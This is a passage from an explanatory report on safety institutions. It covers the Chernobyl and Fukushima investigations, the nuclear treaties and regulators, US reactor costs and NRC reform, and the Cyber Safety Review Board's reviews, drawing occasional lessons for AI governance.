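The explosion killed two workers that night, and radiation sickness killed 28 more people within weeks, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Chernobyl Accident 1986*. Estimates of later deaths differ widely. *Top Secret Chernobyl* (Savranskaya, 2020), a collection of declassified documents, includes a 2005 United Nations estimate of 4,000 deaths among cleanup workers and evacuees, and a Greenpeace estimate of 200,000 deaths between 1990 and 2004.

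### How Sweden exposed the accident

The Soviet government at first told nobody abroad about the accident. On the morning of 28 April, radiation alarms went off at Sweden's Forsmark nuclear plant, and Swedish scientists soon worked out that the contamination came from a Soviet reactor. The dust had travelled about 900 miles. The CIA heard of the accident from Sweden that day, before the official Soviet announcement.

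The IAEA received no official notice until two days after the explosion, according to GAO's *Nuclear Power Safety* (1988). By then radiation had spread over much of Europe, and governments there were confused and angry. The European Parliament condemned the Soviet refusal to give prompt and precise information.

### Warnings that changed nothing

Soviet secrecy had also kept information from the people running the reactors. In 1975 an accident damaged the first reactor at the Leningrad plant, an RBMK like those at Chernobyl. It showed that the chain reaction could run out of control in one part of the core, and some experts now consider it a precursor of Chernobyl. The organisations that ran Soviet plants did not share such information with each other, so the staff at Chernobyl never learned what had caused the Leningrad accident. In September 1982 fuel failed in one of Chernobyl's reactors.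 The authorities classified the accident, according to the Wilson Center, an American research institute that has published a KGB report on it from that month.

The third warning reached the other plants, so secrecy does not explain why it failed. In 1983, engineers at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania found that inserting the control rods could raise the reactor's power. The RBMK's chief designer told the other plants, promised to change the rods, and proposed a limit on how many could be fully withdrawn. He did not change them, and nobody imposed the limit. Apparently, many people believed that the dangerous conditions would never arise. The American warnings after Davis-Besse had stalled inside the manufacturer and the regulator. The Ignalina warning went further, but the Soviet Union had no independent regulator to turn it into a rule.

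### Two accounts of the same accident

In August 1986 Soviet scientists presented their explanation to an IAEA meeting in Vienna. They acknowledged the effect of steam but attributed the accident to an unlikely series of rule violations by the staff. They did not mention the flaw in the rods. The next month INSAG published the *Summary Report on the Post-accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), known as INSAG-1, which it had prepared jointly with the Soviet team. The group found the Soviet account plausible and, as it later admitted, "made no attempt to generate alternative scenarios".

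Soviet leaders already had a fuller account. On 3 July, Boris Shcherbina, who led the government's inquiry, told the Politburo that the staff had broken rules but that the RBMK's design was also dangerous. He reported 381 emergency shutdowns at RBMK plants during one five-year plan.

INSAG revised its account in the 1992 report, known as INSAG-7.

| Subject | INSAG-1 | INSAG-7 |
|---|---|---|
| Running the reactor below 700 megawatts | The rules forbade it | No rule forbade it, though one should have |
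| Switching off the emergency cooling | A violation | The chief engineer could allow it and did; it probably made no difference |
| Blocking an automatic shutdown linked to the turbines | The shutdown would have saved the reactor | Procedures required the block at low power; the shutdown might have destroyed the reactor sooner |
| Leaving too few rods in the core | A violation | A violation, but operators did not know its full importance, and the equipment that calculated the figure was 50 metres from the controls and took 10 to 15 minutes |
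| Flaw in the rods | Absent | Probably decisive |

INSAG still criticised the operators severely, especially for improvising changes to the test when they could not reach the planned power. Anatoly Dyatlov, the plant's former deputy chief engineer, objected in Nuclear Engineering International that the revised report still misunderstood how the water had behaved in the core.

INSAG-1 went wrong because it relied on the organisations under investigation for almost all its information. The NTSB had a similar problem when Boeing did not volunteer its fuel tank study, but the NTSB could at least issue subpoenas and examine the wreckage. INSAG had no power to demand Soviet documents. It also had little evidence for judging whether the rules that the operators had supposedly broken were sensible, or even existed; the claim about 700 megawatts, for example, came from oral statements by Soviet experts.

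Many outsiders had their own reasons to accept the account that blamed Chernobyl's operators. Western nuclear companies wanted to reassure the public that such an accident could not happen in their own countries, and their spokesmen endorsed the emphasis on human error, according to a history in Nuclear Engineering International. GAO's 1988 report repeated that the operators had violated procedures and switched off safety systems.

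The data the Soviet team provided helped expose the omission. When analysts abroad put the figures into their own models, some could not reproduce the published power surge, so they looked for another cause and identified the control rods. Soviet experts acknowledged the effect in 1987, and two Soviet commissions later supplied much of the evidence for INSAG-7. Outsiders could use physics to check the Soviet account, but not to find out who had known about the flaw since 1983.

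### The agreements of 1986

Experts from 62 countries drafted two treaties between 21 July and 15 August 1986, according to the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986). The agency's members adopted both on 26 September. The drafters could work quickly because the IAEA had already issued voluntary guidelines on the same subjects.

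The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident requires a country to notify "forthwith" the IAEA and any state that may be affected of what happened, when and where. It must then supply details such as the size and likely path of the release. This duty applies only if radioactive material has crossed or may cross a border and could affect safety in another country. The country that had the accident is the first to judge whether it meets that test. Some governments worried that this left room for another delay like the one in 1986.

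The Convention on Assistance lets a country ask others for experts, equipment or medical treatment. Those countries must reply promptly, but they may refuse. The requesting country normally directs the work on its own territory.

Neither treaty provides for fines or inspections. Disputes over the notification treaty can go to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, but a country may opt out of both procedures when it joins. The treaty now has 136 parties, including four international organisations, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*.

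### Operators, a scale and a third treaty

In May 1989 nuclear operators from East and West met in Moscow and founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO). It took INPO's methods abroad. Members share reports of events and send experts to inspect one another's plants. Because the members are operators, not governments, Soviet and American engineers could visit each other's reactors without a treaty. WANO keeps its inspection reports confidential and cannot close a plant. INPO has the same limits, but it can rely on the NRC to act against a bad plant, while WANO has no such backing in countries with weak regulators.

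In 1990 the IAEA and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency introduced the International Nuclear Event Scale to help officials explain quickly how serious an event is. Levels 1 to 3 are incidents and levels 4 to 7 are accidents, and each level is roughly ten times as severe as the one below it. Three Mile Island is rated 5 and Chernobyl 7. The country where the event happened assigns the rating, and using the scale is voluntary.

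The 1986 treaties dealt with what happens after an accident. The Convention on Nuclear Safety, adopted in June 1994, was the first treaty on preventing one. Each party must maintain an independent regulator, make each plant's licence holder chiefly responsible for safety, assess its plants and prepare for emergencies. The treaty covers only civil power plants on land and sets no detailed technical standards.

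The IAEA's *The Convention on Nuclear Safety (CNS)* calls the treaty's peer review "non-coercive". It normally takes place every three years. For the meeting of April 2026, it worked as follows:

1. Each country had to submit a report on its own safety measures by 1 September 2025.
2. Other countries read the reports and sent written questions by 15 December.
3. The answers were due by 16 March 2026.
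4. At the meeting in Vienna, countries presented their reports to one of seven groups and took further questions.
5. Each group agreed on a review of every country in it, and the full meeting then adopted a summary.

The groups and the full meeting both decide by consensus. A country therefore has a say in the wording of its own review, which makes harsh criticism unlikely.

### Why rivals agreed, and why they stopped there

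Fallout gave every government in Europe an interest in early warning, regardless of its view of the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union also needed to repair its reputation. On 9 May 1986 it offered to give the IAEA information about the accident, and foreign criticism softened once it promised a full report. Rival states gave up little by joining the notification treaty, since they did not have to open a plant to foreigners or reveal how a reactor worked. The nuclear powers also made sure that they would not have to report minor accidents with weapons.

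Some governments wanted binding safety standards and compulsory inspections, pointing out that IAEA experts had never inspected the Chernobyl reactor. Many countries, including the United States, refused, arguing that such a system would infringe their sovereignty, cost a lot and do little good. American officials added that countries would settle on "the lowest common denominator". Poorer IAEA members feared that new safety programmes would take money from technical aid, and nuclear powers feared that they would take money from inspections meant to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons.

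The American objection had some basis, because a standard that dozens of governments must accept will probably be weak. But countries were not adopting strong standards voluntarily. In a 1983 survey, only nine had officially endorsed the IAEA's standards or made them a regulatory requirement, and three of those had no operating nuclear plant. The agency sent teams to inspect plants at governments' invitation, but none of the 16 visits it had completed by April 1987 was to the United States or the Soviet Union. INSAG later concluded that independent technical review would surely have revealed the RBMK's flaws.

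Distrust limits even voluntary help. Hatz summarises research on American nuclear cooperation with the Soviet Union, Russia and China, which found that sharing complex safety technology requires great trust because each side may expose sensitive information. Rival AI powers would also face this difficulty.

### How well countries comply

The notification treaty had a small test in autumn 2017, when monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium. As in 1986, countries learned of the release from their own instruments. No country reported an accident. Scientists traced the probable source to the southern Urals, where Russia's Mayak complex reprocesses nuclear fuel, but Russia denied responsibility. The treaty arguably did not require a report, because the amounts were too small to endanger people elsewhere in Europe.

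Countries with reactors comply fairly well with the paperwork required by the 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety. The contracting parties' *Summary Report* (2026) records that 87 of the 98 parties attended the April meeting. The 13 parties that submitted no report have no nuclear power plants. Eleven parties reported late, including China, which has dozens of reactors. Countries answered 96% of the 5,481 written questions on time. Bangladesh, which was building its first plant, did not answer its questions.

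It is much harder to show that the reviews make reactors safer. The IAEA says they do, but mainly describes activities such as writing reports and exchanging good practices. A 2010 survey for GAO's *Nuclear Safety* collected the opinions of the governments under review. They particularly valued the duties to set up a strong regulator and report on their own safety, although some raised concerns about limited public access.

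The RBMKs became safer through engineering changes that began before the 1994 treaty. Soviet engineers added neutron absorbers to the cores, raised the fuel's enrichment, and made the emergency shutdown faster. GAO's *Nuclear Power Safety* (1991) still found serious problems in older Soviet-designed plants. Lithuania closed its Ignalina plant because the European Union made closure a condition of membership, a kind of pressure that none of the nuclear treaties can apply.

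### Zaporizhzhia

The 1994 treaty places responsibility for a plant on the state with jurisdiction over it. Russian forces seized Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, the largest in Europe, in March 2022, and Ukraine's regulator can no longer inspect it. In its report for the 2026 review, Russia claimed jurisdiction over the plant. Every EU country except Hungary, along with 11 other states, rejected this claim in the EEAS's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026) and listed ten articles of the treaty that Russia was preventing Ukraine from fulfilling.

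The treaty's only procedure for such a dispute is consultation between the parties. *10th Review Meeting of the IAEA Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), by the French regulator ASNR, describes "lively yet constructive" discussions before the meeting reached consensus. The agreed summary mentions that "one Contracting Party" had lost control of a plant in an armed conflict, but does not name the party or identify who took the plant. Russia was one of three countries chosen to present at a session on strengthening national regulators.

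The IAEA has been more useful on the ground, where it keeps experts at Zaporizhzhia and Ukraine's other nuclear plants. This gives governments a source of information besides the two armies, but the agency cannot make either side stop fighting. In September 2026 the head of Russia's state nuclear company told the agency's director that Ukraine had carried out more than 750 attacks around the Zaporizhzhia plant in four and a half months (Teslova, 2026, *Rosatom chief, UN nuclear watchdog director general discuss Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant’s safety*). That month 63 countries voted for an IAEA resolution demanding that Ukraine regain control of the plant, the Ukrainian news agency UNN (2026) reported.

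Reactors need electricity for cooling even when they are shut down, and the war in Ukraine has repeatedly cut off all outside power at Zaporizhzhia and Chernobyl. The European regulators' groups ENSREG and WENRA warned in *ENSREG-WENRA Statement on Ukraine 2026* (2026) that nuclear plants are not built to run on emergency diesel generators for long periods. Trapnell's *Ukraine nuclear accident risk soars ahead of Trump summit with Putin, Xi* (2026) reports that on 16 November, three groups of regulators representing 38 countries warned that Russian attacks could black out Ukraine's entire grid and lead to a release of radioactive material.

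## Fukushima and the costs of the reaction

By 2011 Japan had nearly all the institutions that other countries had built after earlier nuclear accidents. It had a regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), and a separate commission to check NISA's work. It had joined the 1986 treaties and the Convention on Nuclear Safety, and its power companies belonged to WANO, an association of operators that inspect one another's plants. In 2007 an IAEA mission judged NISA effectively independent of the officials who promoted nuclear power. Four years later, three reactors melted down at Fukushima Daiichi, a plant owned by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO).

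### A wave that TEPCO had calculated

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake cut the plant off from the grid. The three running reactors shut down automatically, and diesel generators started the cooling pumps. About 50 minutes later a tsunami 13 to 15 metres high flooded the site. Those three reactors stood on ground only 10 metres above sea level, and most of their generators and switchgear were in basements. The pumps stopped, and all three cores melted over the next few days. About 150,000 people left their homes.

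The Onagawa plant was closer to the earthquake's centre, but its owner had built it almost 15 metres above the sea, and it shut down safely.

TEPCO originally designed Fukushima Daiichi for a tsunami of 3.1 metres and raised the figure to 5.7 metres in 2002. That July, a government panel warned that a major tsunami could start anywhere along the ocean trench off Japan's north-east coast, including off Fukushima. When TEPCO applied this assessment to the plant in 2008, it calculated a wave of more than 15 metres. A senior executive, Sakae Muto, asked a civil engineering society to study the method and ordered no new defences in the meantime. TEPCO gave NISA the result on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami.

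Japanese courts have disagreed about how much weight this warning deserved. In 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered four former executives to pay the company 13 trillion yen, about $90 billion. The Tokyo High Court reversed the order in June 2025, finding that the tsunami had not been foreseeable, according to JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling* (2025). The Supreme Court had already found the state not liable, as the anti-nuclear group CNIC reported in *News Watch*. The Supreme Court reasoned that a seawall based on the 2002 assessment would probably not have stopped the much larger wave that came. One judge dissented, arguing that watertight rooms for the electrical equipment could have prevented the accident.

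These rulings concern whether anyone had a legal duty to act on uncertain evidence. A safety investigator can instead ask whether a cheap precaution was available. TEPCO could have put some generators on higher ground without first settling how large a tsunami to expect.

### Regulatory capture in Japan

Japan's parliament appointed its own commission under Kiyoshi Kurokawa, a doctor and former science adviser to the government. The commission interviewed more than 1,100 people and had to use its power to demand documents when NISA ignored its requests. In July 2012 it called the accident "profoundly manmade" and blamed it on "collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO".

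NISA was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which promoted nuclear power. Retired ministry officials often took jobs with the companies they had overseen. The commission found that regulators had told power companies they did not need to plan for a long loss of all electricity, then asked the companies to write the justification. NISA and TEPCO had also known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all power, but NISA did not make TEPCO fix the problem. This was regulatory capture, although NISA also lacked expertise and relied on the companies for much of its technical knowledge.

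An earlier scandal had exposed the same relationship. In 2000, Kei Sugaoka, an engineer who had inspected Fukushima Daiichi for General Electric, told the government that TEPCO had hidden cracks in a reactor component. Officials gave his name to TEPCO and left the company to investigate itself. The public learned of the falsified records two years later. TEPCO's chairman and president resigned, but NISA stayed in the ministry.

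Kierans and colleagues cite research by Juraku and Sugawara that describes a habit of "strategic overlooking" in Japan's nuclear governance before 2011. Officials and companies followed formal procedures but avoided learning things that would have forced them to make expensive changes.

Peer inspection did not fill the gap, partly because WANO's inspectors concentrated on how staff ran a plant rather than on design flaws such as badly placed generators. WANO added some aspects of design and emergency preparation to its inspections after the accident. The Convention on Nuclear Safety relied on Japan to report on itself.

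### The Nuclear Regulation Authority

In September 2012 the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) replaced both NISA and the commission that had checked its work. The prime minister appoints the NRA's five members with parliament's consent. The NRA is attached to the environment ministry, which cannot overrule it, and the law limits the return of NRA staff to ministries that promote nuclear power. At first, however, most of its staff came from NISA.

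The NRA's new standards took effect in July 2013. Existing reactors had to meet them too:

- Companies must recalculate the largest earthquake and tsunami that could strike each site and protect the plant against them.
- Important parts of a plant may not stand on a fault that could still move.
- Each plant must have extra power supplies and pumps, some of them mobile.
- Each must also have a separate facility that can keep the reactor under control after a terrorist attack.

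The first reactor restarted under these standards in August 2015. Its owner had to shut it down again in March 2020 because the anti-terrorism facility was not finished by the deadline, which the NRA refused to extend. NISA had rarely confronted a company in this way.

Japan had 54 reactors in 2011, according to the American Nuclear Society's *New PM, restarts, ongoing cleanup on 15th anniversary of Fukushima accident* (2026). Companies have since permanently closed 21. Of the remaining 33, 15 had restarted by July 2026, and only ten of the other 18 had applied to restart, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Japan* (2026). Nuclear power supplied about 30% of Japan's electricity before the accident and 9% in 2024 (US EIA, 2026). The government wants it to supply about 20% by 2040.

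Regulatory review accounts for only part of the delay, as the dates below show. Most of the dates come from *Current Status of Nuclear Power Plants in Japan* (2026), a list by JAIF, the country's nuclear industry association.

| Reactor | Application | NRA decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sendai 1 | July 2013 | Approved September 2014 | Restarted August 2015 |
| Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 | September 2013 | Approved December 2017 | Restarted January 2026 |
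| Tokai 2 | May 2014 | Approved September 2018 | Safety work due to finish December 2026 |
| Tsuruga 2 | November 2015 | Refused November 2024 | Still shut |

At Tokai 2, the review took just over four years and the safety work has taken more than eight. In 2023 the owner stopped work after finding gaps in the concrete of the new seawall, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Japan*. At Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the NRA barred TEPCO from operating the plant from 2021 to 2023 because of the company's own security failures, and TEPCO then needed the local governor's consent. The NRA refused Tsuruga 2 because it could not rule out an active fault under the reactor.

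Like NISA before it, the NRA depends on companies for its data. In January 2026 Chubu Electric admitted that it had falsified earthquake data for its Hamaoka plant. The NRA paused its review of the plant on 14 January, according to the Renewable Energy Institute's *Japan's Nuclear Power Targets from Impossible (2030) to Hardly Achievable (2040)* (2026). In July the NRA announced that Chubu had tried to hide data after the investigation began. Unlike the officials who handled Sugaoka's complaint, the NRA itself investigated the company and published its findings.

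### Preparing for a failure nobody predicted

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the NRC ordered American plants to prepare for explosions or fires that could destroy large parts of a site. NISA learned of these measures but did not pass them on to TEPCO. Kurokawa's commission thought the measures might have prevented the meltdowns.

The NRC went further in March 2012. It ordered every plant to be able to keep its fuel cool after losing its normal power supplies, whatever had caused the loss. The industry's answer, called FLEX, has three stages:

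1. For the first hours, operators use equipment already in place, such as batteries and steam-driven pumps.
2. Staff then connect portable pumps and generators stored on site.
3. More equipment arrives within about 24 hours from depots in Memphis and Phoenix. It has standard connectors so that it fits any plant.

Portable equipment can restore power without anyone having predicted what would cut it. Suppose ten different hazards could each disable a plant's power once in 100,000 years, a total risk of one in 10,000 a year. If engineers foresee two and block them completely, the risk falls by 20%. If they buy portable equipment that works half the time against any of the ten, it falls by 50%. Specific defences would be better if engineers could foresee and block six, because the risk would then fall by 60%. Japan's standards require both approaches.

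Portable equipment also has to survive the flood or earthquake that makes it necessary. In January 2019 the NRC's commissioners voted three to two to make the 2012 requirements permanent, but they dropped a proposal to make all plants protect the equipment against floods and earthquakes as severe as updated estimates predicted, leaving such changes to case-by-case decisions. No American plant has since had an emergency like Fukushima's, so the only evidence of how well crews would use FLEX in one comes from drills.

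### Deaths from the shutdown

The reaction to the accident probably killed more people than the radiation did. An estimated 1,232 people died because of the evacuation, according to a research brief by Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2020). Many were old or ill, and some were hospital patients who spent hours on buses without proper care. Fukushima prefecture counts about 2,300 deaths, but that figure includes people displaced by the earthquake and tsunami.

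The brief lists no deaths directly attributed to radiation, although the government later compensated the family of a plant worker who had died of lung cancer. It also cites a projection of 130 eventual cancer deaths. That projection has a range of 15 to 1,100 and is based on the assumption that even tiny doses carry a proportionate risk. Without any evacuation, radiation would have killed more people, but officials could have moved the frailest patients more slowly and with better care.

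Japan's other reactors stopped one by one, many for routine maintenance, and all were off the grid by May 2012. Power companies bought fossil fuels to replace the lost output, and electricity prices rose by as much as 38% in some regions. Neidell and colleagues compared deaths in 21 large cities where prices had risen by different amounts. In very cold weather, more people died where electricity had become more expensive, apparently because they used less heating. They estimated about 1,280 extra deaths in these cities from 2011 to 2014. The cities held 28% of Japan's population, so the national figure would be about 4,600 if the effect was the same elsewhere.

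*Energy Saving May Kill* (He and Tanaka, 2023) examined the government's campaigns to save electricity. Officials set each region's target largely according to how much it had relied on nuclear power. In 2011, the Tokyo region's target was 15%, while Okinawa, which had no nuclear power, had none. The study found that unusually hot or cold days killed more people in places and years with higher targets, especially in summer. In one survey of the Tokyo area, 71% of respondents said they had set their air conditioners to a warmer temperature. The paper estimated that the campaigns caused nearly 7,710 premature deaths a year, about 0.6% of all deaths in Japan.

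The two studies disagree about summer, when Neidell and colleagues found that prices had no effect. According to He and Tanaka, the results differ because higher prices accounted for only 10% to 30% of the fall in electricity use. Most people cut back because the government and their neighbours expected them to. The two death tolls may overlap, so adding them could count some deaths twice.

If the larger estimate is right, Japan would have needed more than five accidents a year, each as deadly as Fukushima by the brief's figures, for the shutdown to save lives overall. Nobody thinks the reactors were that dangerous. However, another accident could have been worse than Fukushima, where the wind carried most of the fallout out to sea. The earthquake also damaged coal, oil and gas plants, so some of the 2011 shortage would have happened without the shutdown. The government could also have told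 old people to keep their air conditioning on.

These deaths don't measure the harm done by the NRA's standards. Every reactor had stopped at least once before the NRA existed, and the first two to restart, in July 2012, did so under interim rules amid large protests. A trusted regulator might have persuaded local governments to let the safest reactors run while it reviewed the others.

### What made American reactors expensive

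Supporters and opponents of an NRC for AI both have reason to study how the original affected the cost of reactors. The physicist Bernard Cohen argued in *The Nuclear Energy Option* (1990) that changing regulations had quadrupled the cost of a plant, after adjusting for inflation. He reported that during the 1970s the amount of steel needed for a typical plant grew by 41%, concrete by 27% and piping by 50%. Builders also had to tear out finished work when the rules changed.

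Delay was expensive in itself because interest rates were high. A company that had borrowed $2 billion at 12% would owe another $509 million if its finished plant stood idle for two years.

*Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) compared 349 reactors in seven countries. American reactors that opened after Three Mile Island typically cost nearly three times as much as earlier ones, even without interest. But costs had been climbing steeply since the late 1960s, so the accident cannot have started the trend. Orders for new reactors had also collapsed after 1974 as demand for electricity grew more slowly. In South Korea, which built similar designs repeatedly, costs fell slightly. Critics objected that the study left out interest, which is a large part of what customers pay for a slow project.

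The most detailed breakdown is in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020), which splits the cost of American plants into dozens of components and traces why each changed. More than half of the increase from 1976 to 1987 came from "soft" costs such as engineering and worker supervision. The cost of the containment building more than doubled from 1976 to 2017, only partly because of safety rules. Workers on recent projects were far less productive than the industry had expected.

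The effects of regulation and poor management are hard to separate in these figures, because a new rule can leave crews waiting while engineers redesign a plant. The reaction to Three Mile Island added to costs that were already out of control, but the evidence does not support the claim that it was their main cause.

The two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia had a problem similar to Tokai 2's. The NRC took about four years to license them, and the builders took more than 11 years to finish the second reactor. The project cost about $35 billion, compared with an original estimate of $14 billion. Construction began before the detailed design was complete, many prefabricated parts were defective, and the reactors' designer, Westinghouse, went bankrupt in 2017.

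### The NRC overhaul since 2025

On 23 May 2025 President Trump ordered a "wholesale revision" of the NRC's rules, with final versions due within 18 months, according to the NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*. The order requires the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months, weigh the economic and security benefits of nuclear power, and reconsider the assumption that even tiny radiation doses carry a proportionate risk. In June 2025 Trump dismissed NRC commissioner Christopher Hanson before his term ended.

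The NRC had moved quickly by autumn 2026. In March it completed a new licensing framework, which Congress had requested in 2019. The American Action Forum, a think tank that supports the change, notes that only two reactors had started operating under the previous process in nearly 40 years. In October the NRC finalised a rule that lets companies use test data from reactors built for the energy and defence departments, but they must still show that their own designs meet the NRC's requirements.

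Another October rule is meant to finish most contested licensing hearings in about a year and the simplest in six months (Newsroom America, *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases*, 2026). Hearings will begin while the NRC's staff are still reviewing the application. In November the NRC limited its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of independent experts, to novel or safety-significant questions (Newsroom America, *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing*, 2026). The largest change, a rewrite of the licensing and oversight rules for old and new plants, was still a proposal in September (gHale, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*, 2026).

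The changes could help companies that now spend years preparing and defending applications. They will help less with construction, where Vogtle lost most of its time and money. No company has yet built and run a reactor under the new rules, so their effect on safety is unknown. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said the hearing rule showed how the agency was "enabling the safe and secure deployment and expansion of nuclear technologies". In 1979 the Kemeny Commission criticised the NRC for still seeing itself as a supporter of a growing industry.

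### Whether trust needed the rules

Supporters of deregulation start from nuclear power's safety record. Hannah Ritchie's *What are the safest and cleanest sources of energy?* (2020) estimates that coal kills about 25 people for each terawatt-hour of electricity, mostly through air pollution. Nuclear power kills about 0.03, even with Chernobyl and Fukushima included. If a safety rule makes a reactor too expensive to build and a coal plant runs instead, the rule may lead to more deaths.

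Opponents reply that people will not accept reactors unless they trust whoever inspects them. Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, warned after Trump's order that the American industry would fail if it did not put safety first. Japan's experience partly supports him. Its reactors stood idle because governors, judges and voters no longer believed official assurances, and looser rules would probably not have changed their minds. In February 2023 an Asahi newspaper poll found a majority in favour of restarts for the first time since the accident, though energy prices had jumped the previous year.

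The need for trust does not justify every rule. Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority gained credibility by refusing applications and exposing false data, and the public can value that independence without knowing the technical details of a plant's design. Changing the requirements for a half-built reactor is harder to defend, because it can add greatly to the reactor's cost for a small gain in safety.

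Companies can lose trust even when the regulator does its job. On 14 September 2026, Chubu Electric's president and chairman resigned over the falsified data, and the company withdrew its application to restart Hamaoka, which had produced no electricity since May 2011. *Mapa de las centrales nucleares de Japón en 2026* (Nippon.com, 2026) reports that the scandal revived public distrust of nuclear power and set back the government's energy policy.

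## The Cyber Safety Review Board, an air-crash board for software

The United States had no accident board for software in December 2020, when the public learned that Russian intelligence had broken into SolarWinds, a company that supplied software to the federal government and thousands of businesses. The hackers had used malicious code and a flaw in a Microsoft product to steal information from the Treasury and other agencies. The breach became a focusing event, a sudden and visible harm that draws public and political attention to a problem. Security experts had been calling for a software version of the NTSB for decades, according to ProPublica. On 12 May 2021, President Biden ordered the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to set up such a board.

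Biden could act faster than Congress had after the early air crashes, because an executive order does not need a vote. But an executive order cannot provide money or grant subpoena power, and a later president can reverse it. The Cyber Safety Review Board began work in February 2022 and published three reviews before DHS dismissed its members in January 2025.

### Why the board never reviewed SolarWinds

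Biden ordered the board to start with SolarWinds. Instead, the homeland security secretary and the director of CISA, the agency that housed the board, assigned it to review a newly discovered flaw in Log4j, software used by millions of computers. Robert Silvers, the DHS official who chaired the board, said that others had already studied SolarWinds closely and that the White House had agreed to the change. DHS also called the order's 90-day deadline "unachievable".

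GAO at first found that the board had not carried out the order, and its draft report recommended a SolarWinds review. After DHS objected, GAO accepted as substitutes the Log4j report, which mentions SolarWinds only once outside its footnotes, and an unpublished National Security Council review, which GAO had not seen.

Senator Ron Wyden suspected that the board had avoided SolarWinds because a review would have documented serious government negligence. It is hard to know whether he was right, but the suspicion was predictable because federal officials held eight of the board's 15 seats.

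### A board of volunteers

The board was modeled on the NTSB but had few of its powers. Most of the board's rules appear in the Department of Homeland Security's *Cyber Safety Review Board Charter* (2023).

| | NTSB | Cyber Safety Review Board |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Act of Congress | Executive order, and a charter the homeland security secretary could end |
| Members | Five, whom the president nominates for five-year terms | 15 unpaid part-timers, eight from government and seven from the private sector |
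| Investigators | Full-time professionals | The members, with some support staff |
| Evidence | Subpoenas if necessary | Voluntary answers |
| Choice of cases | The law requires it to investigate major air accidents | The president, the secretary or CISA's director decided |
| Reports | Public | For the president, with a public version if the White House allowed it |

The charter called for a budget of $3.2 million and seven full-time support staff, but ProPublica reported in 2024 that the board had no full-time staff or dedicated funding.

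Under the NTSB's party system, company specialists have no vote on the findings, but the Cyber Safety Review Board gave technology executives seats on the board itself. It also promised not to publish any organisation's confidential information without written consent, so a company could keep its embarrassing documents out of the public report.

### Log4j and Lapsus$

The board spent about four and a half months on the Log4j flaw and received answers from more than 80 companies. It found no significant attacks on critical infrastructure through the flaw and made 19 recommendations. Tarah Wheeler, a security executive who had helped write a Harvard proposal for a "cyber NTSB", called the report clear and helpful. But in *The Cyber Safety Review Board Should Investigate Major Historical Incidents*, Wheeler argued that the board was not investigating much more serious events.

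In a review of its own performance, the Cyber Safety Review Board (2022) described Log4j as an "easy" case for getting companies to cooperate. The flaw affected thousands of organisations, few of which were under investigation over it. Some organisations still refused to provide all or part of what the board requested. The board warned that a company that had suffered an attack of its own might have more reason to keep quiet. It also complained that it had too few staff and that its members had filled the gaps in their own time.

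The board asked Congress for a permanent basis in law, limited subpoena power and the authority to promise confidentiality. This resembled the arrangement Congress had given crash investigators in 1934. The Department of Homeland Security drafted the necessary legislation, *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2023), but a year later it still had no sponsor.

The second review covered Lapsus$, a loose group of hackers, some of them teenagers. They broke into large companies with fairly simple methods, such as tricking a phone company into transferring a victim's number to them. Silvers said the first two reviews had led to important government changes, such as new federal rules for mobile phone companies.

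### The stolen Microsoft key

In May and June 2023 hackers linked to the Chinese government broke into the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the ambassador to China, and the hackers downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) explains how the hackers did it.

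When someone logs in to Microsoft's email service, the company's identity system issues a digital pass, called a token, and signs it with a secret key. The email service checks the signature before it opens the mailbox. The hackers had obtained a signing key from 2016, so they could make their own tokens. Microsoft had meant this key to work only for consumer accounts, but a software flaw let the tokens open business and government accounts too. The hackers could open essentially any account on the service, anywhere in the world.

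Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021. It was still replacing consumer keys by hand, and stopped that year after a major outage linked to the process. It had no automatic system to take over and no alarm to warn staff that a key was too old. If it had kept replacing its keys, the stolen one would have been useless by 2023.

The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion. Its security staff had written their own alert, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", which flagged unusual access to mailboxes. The alert used detailed logs that Microsoft provided only to customers who paid for a premium service.

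The board also interviewed Microsoft's competitors and found that they had protections Microsoft lacked. Google, for example, recorded many of the tokens it issued, so it could reject tokens it had not issued. Microsoft could hardly have made this comparison by investigating itself.

The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate". Part of its evidence was the company's explanation of the theft. In September 2023 Microsoft said in a blog post that the hackers had most probably taken the key from a crash dump, a file a computer saves when it fails. Soon afterwards, the company realised that it had never found a crash dump containing the key. It admitted this to the board in November, but called the errors "not material" and did not correct the post until March 2024, after the board had asked about it repeatedly. For six months,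 customers had reason to believe that Microsoft knew how the hackers got the key, when it had investigated 46 hypotheses without finding out.

This was the board's strongest review. It established facts that embarrassed Microsoft, one of the world's most powerful companies, and got the company to correct a misleading public statement before the report came out. It did this without a subpoena, and it praised Microsoft's "full cooperation". If the board followed its own rule on confidential information, Microsoft even agreed to let it publish much of the evidence against the company.

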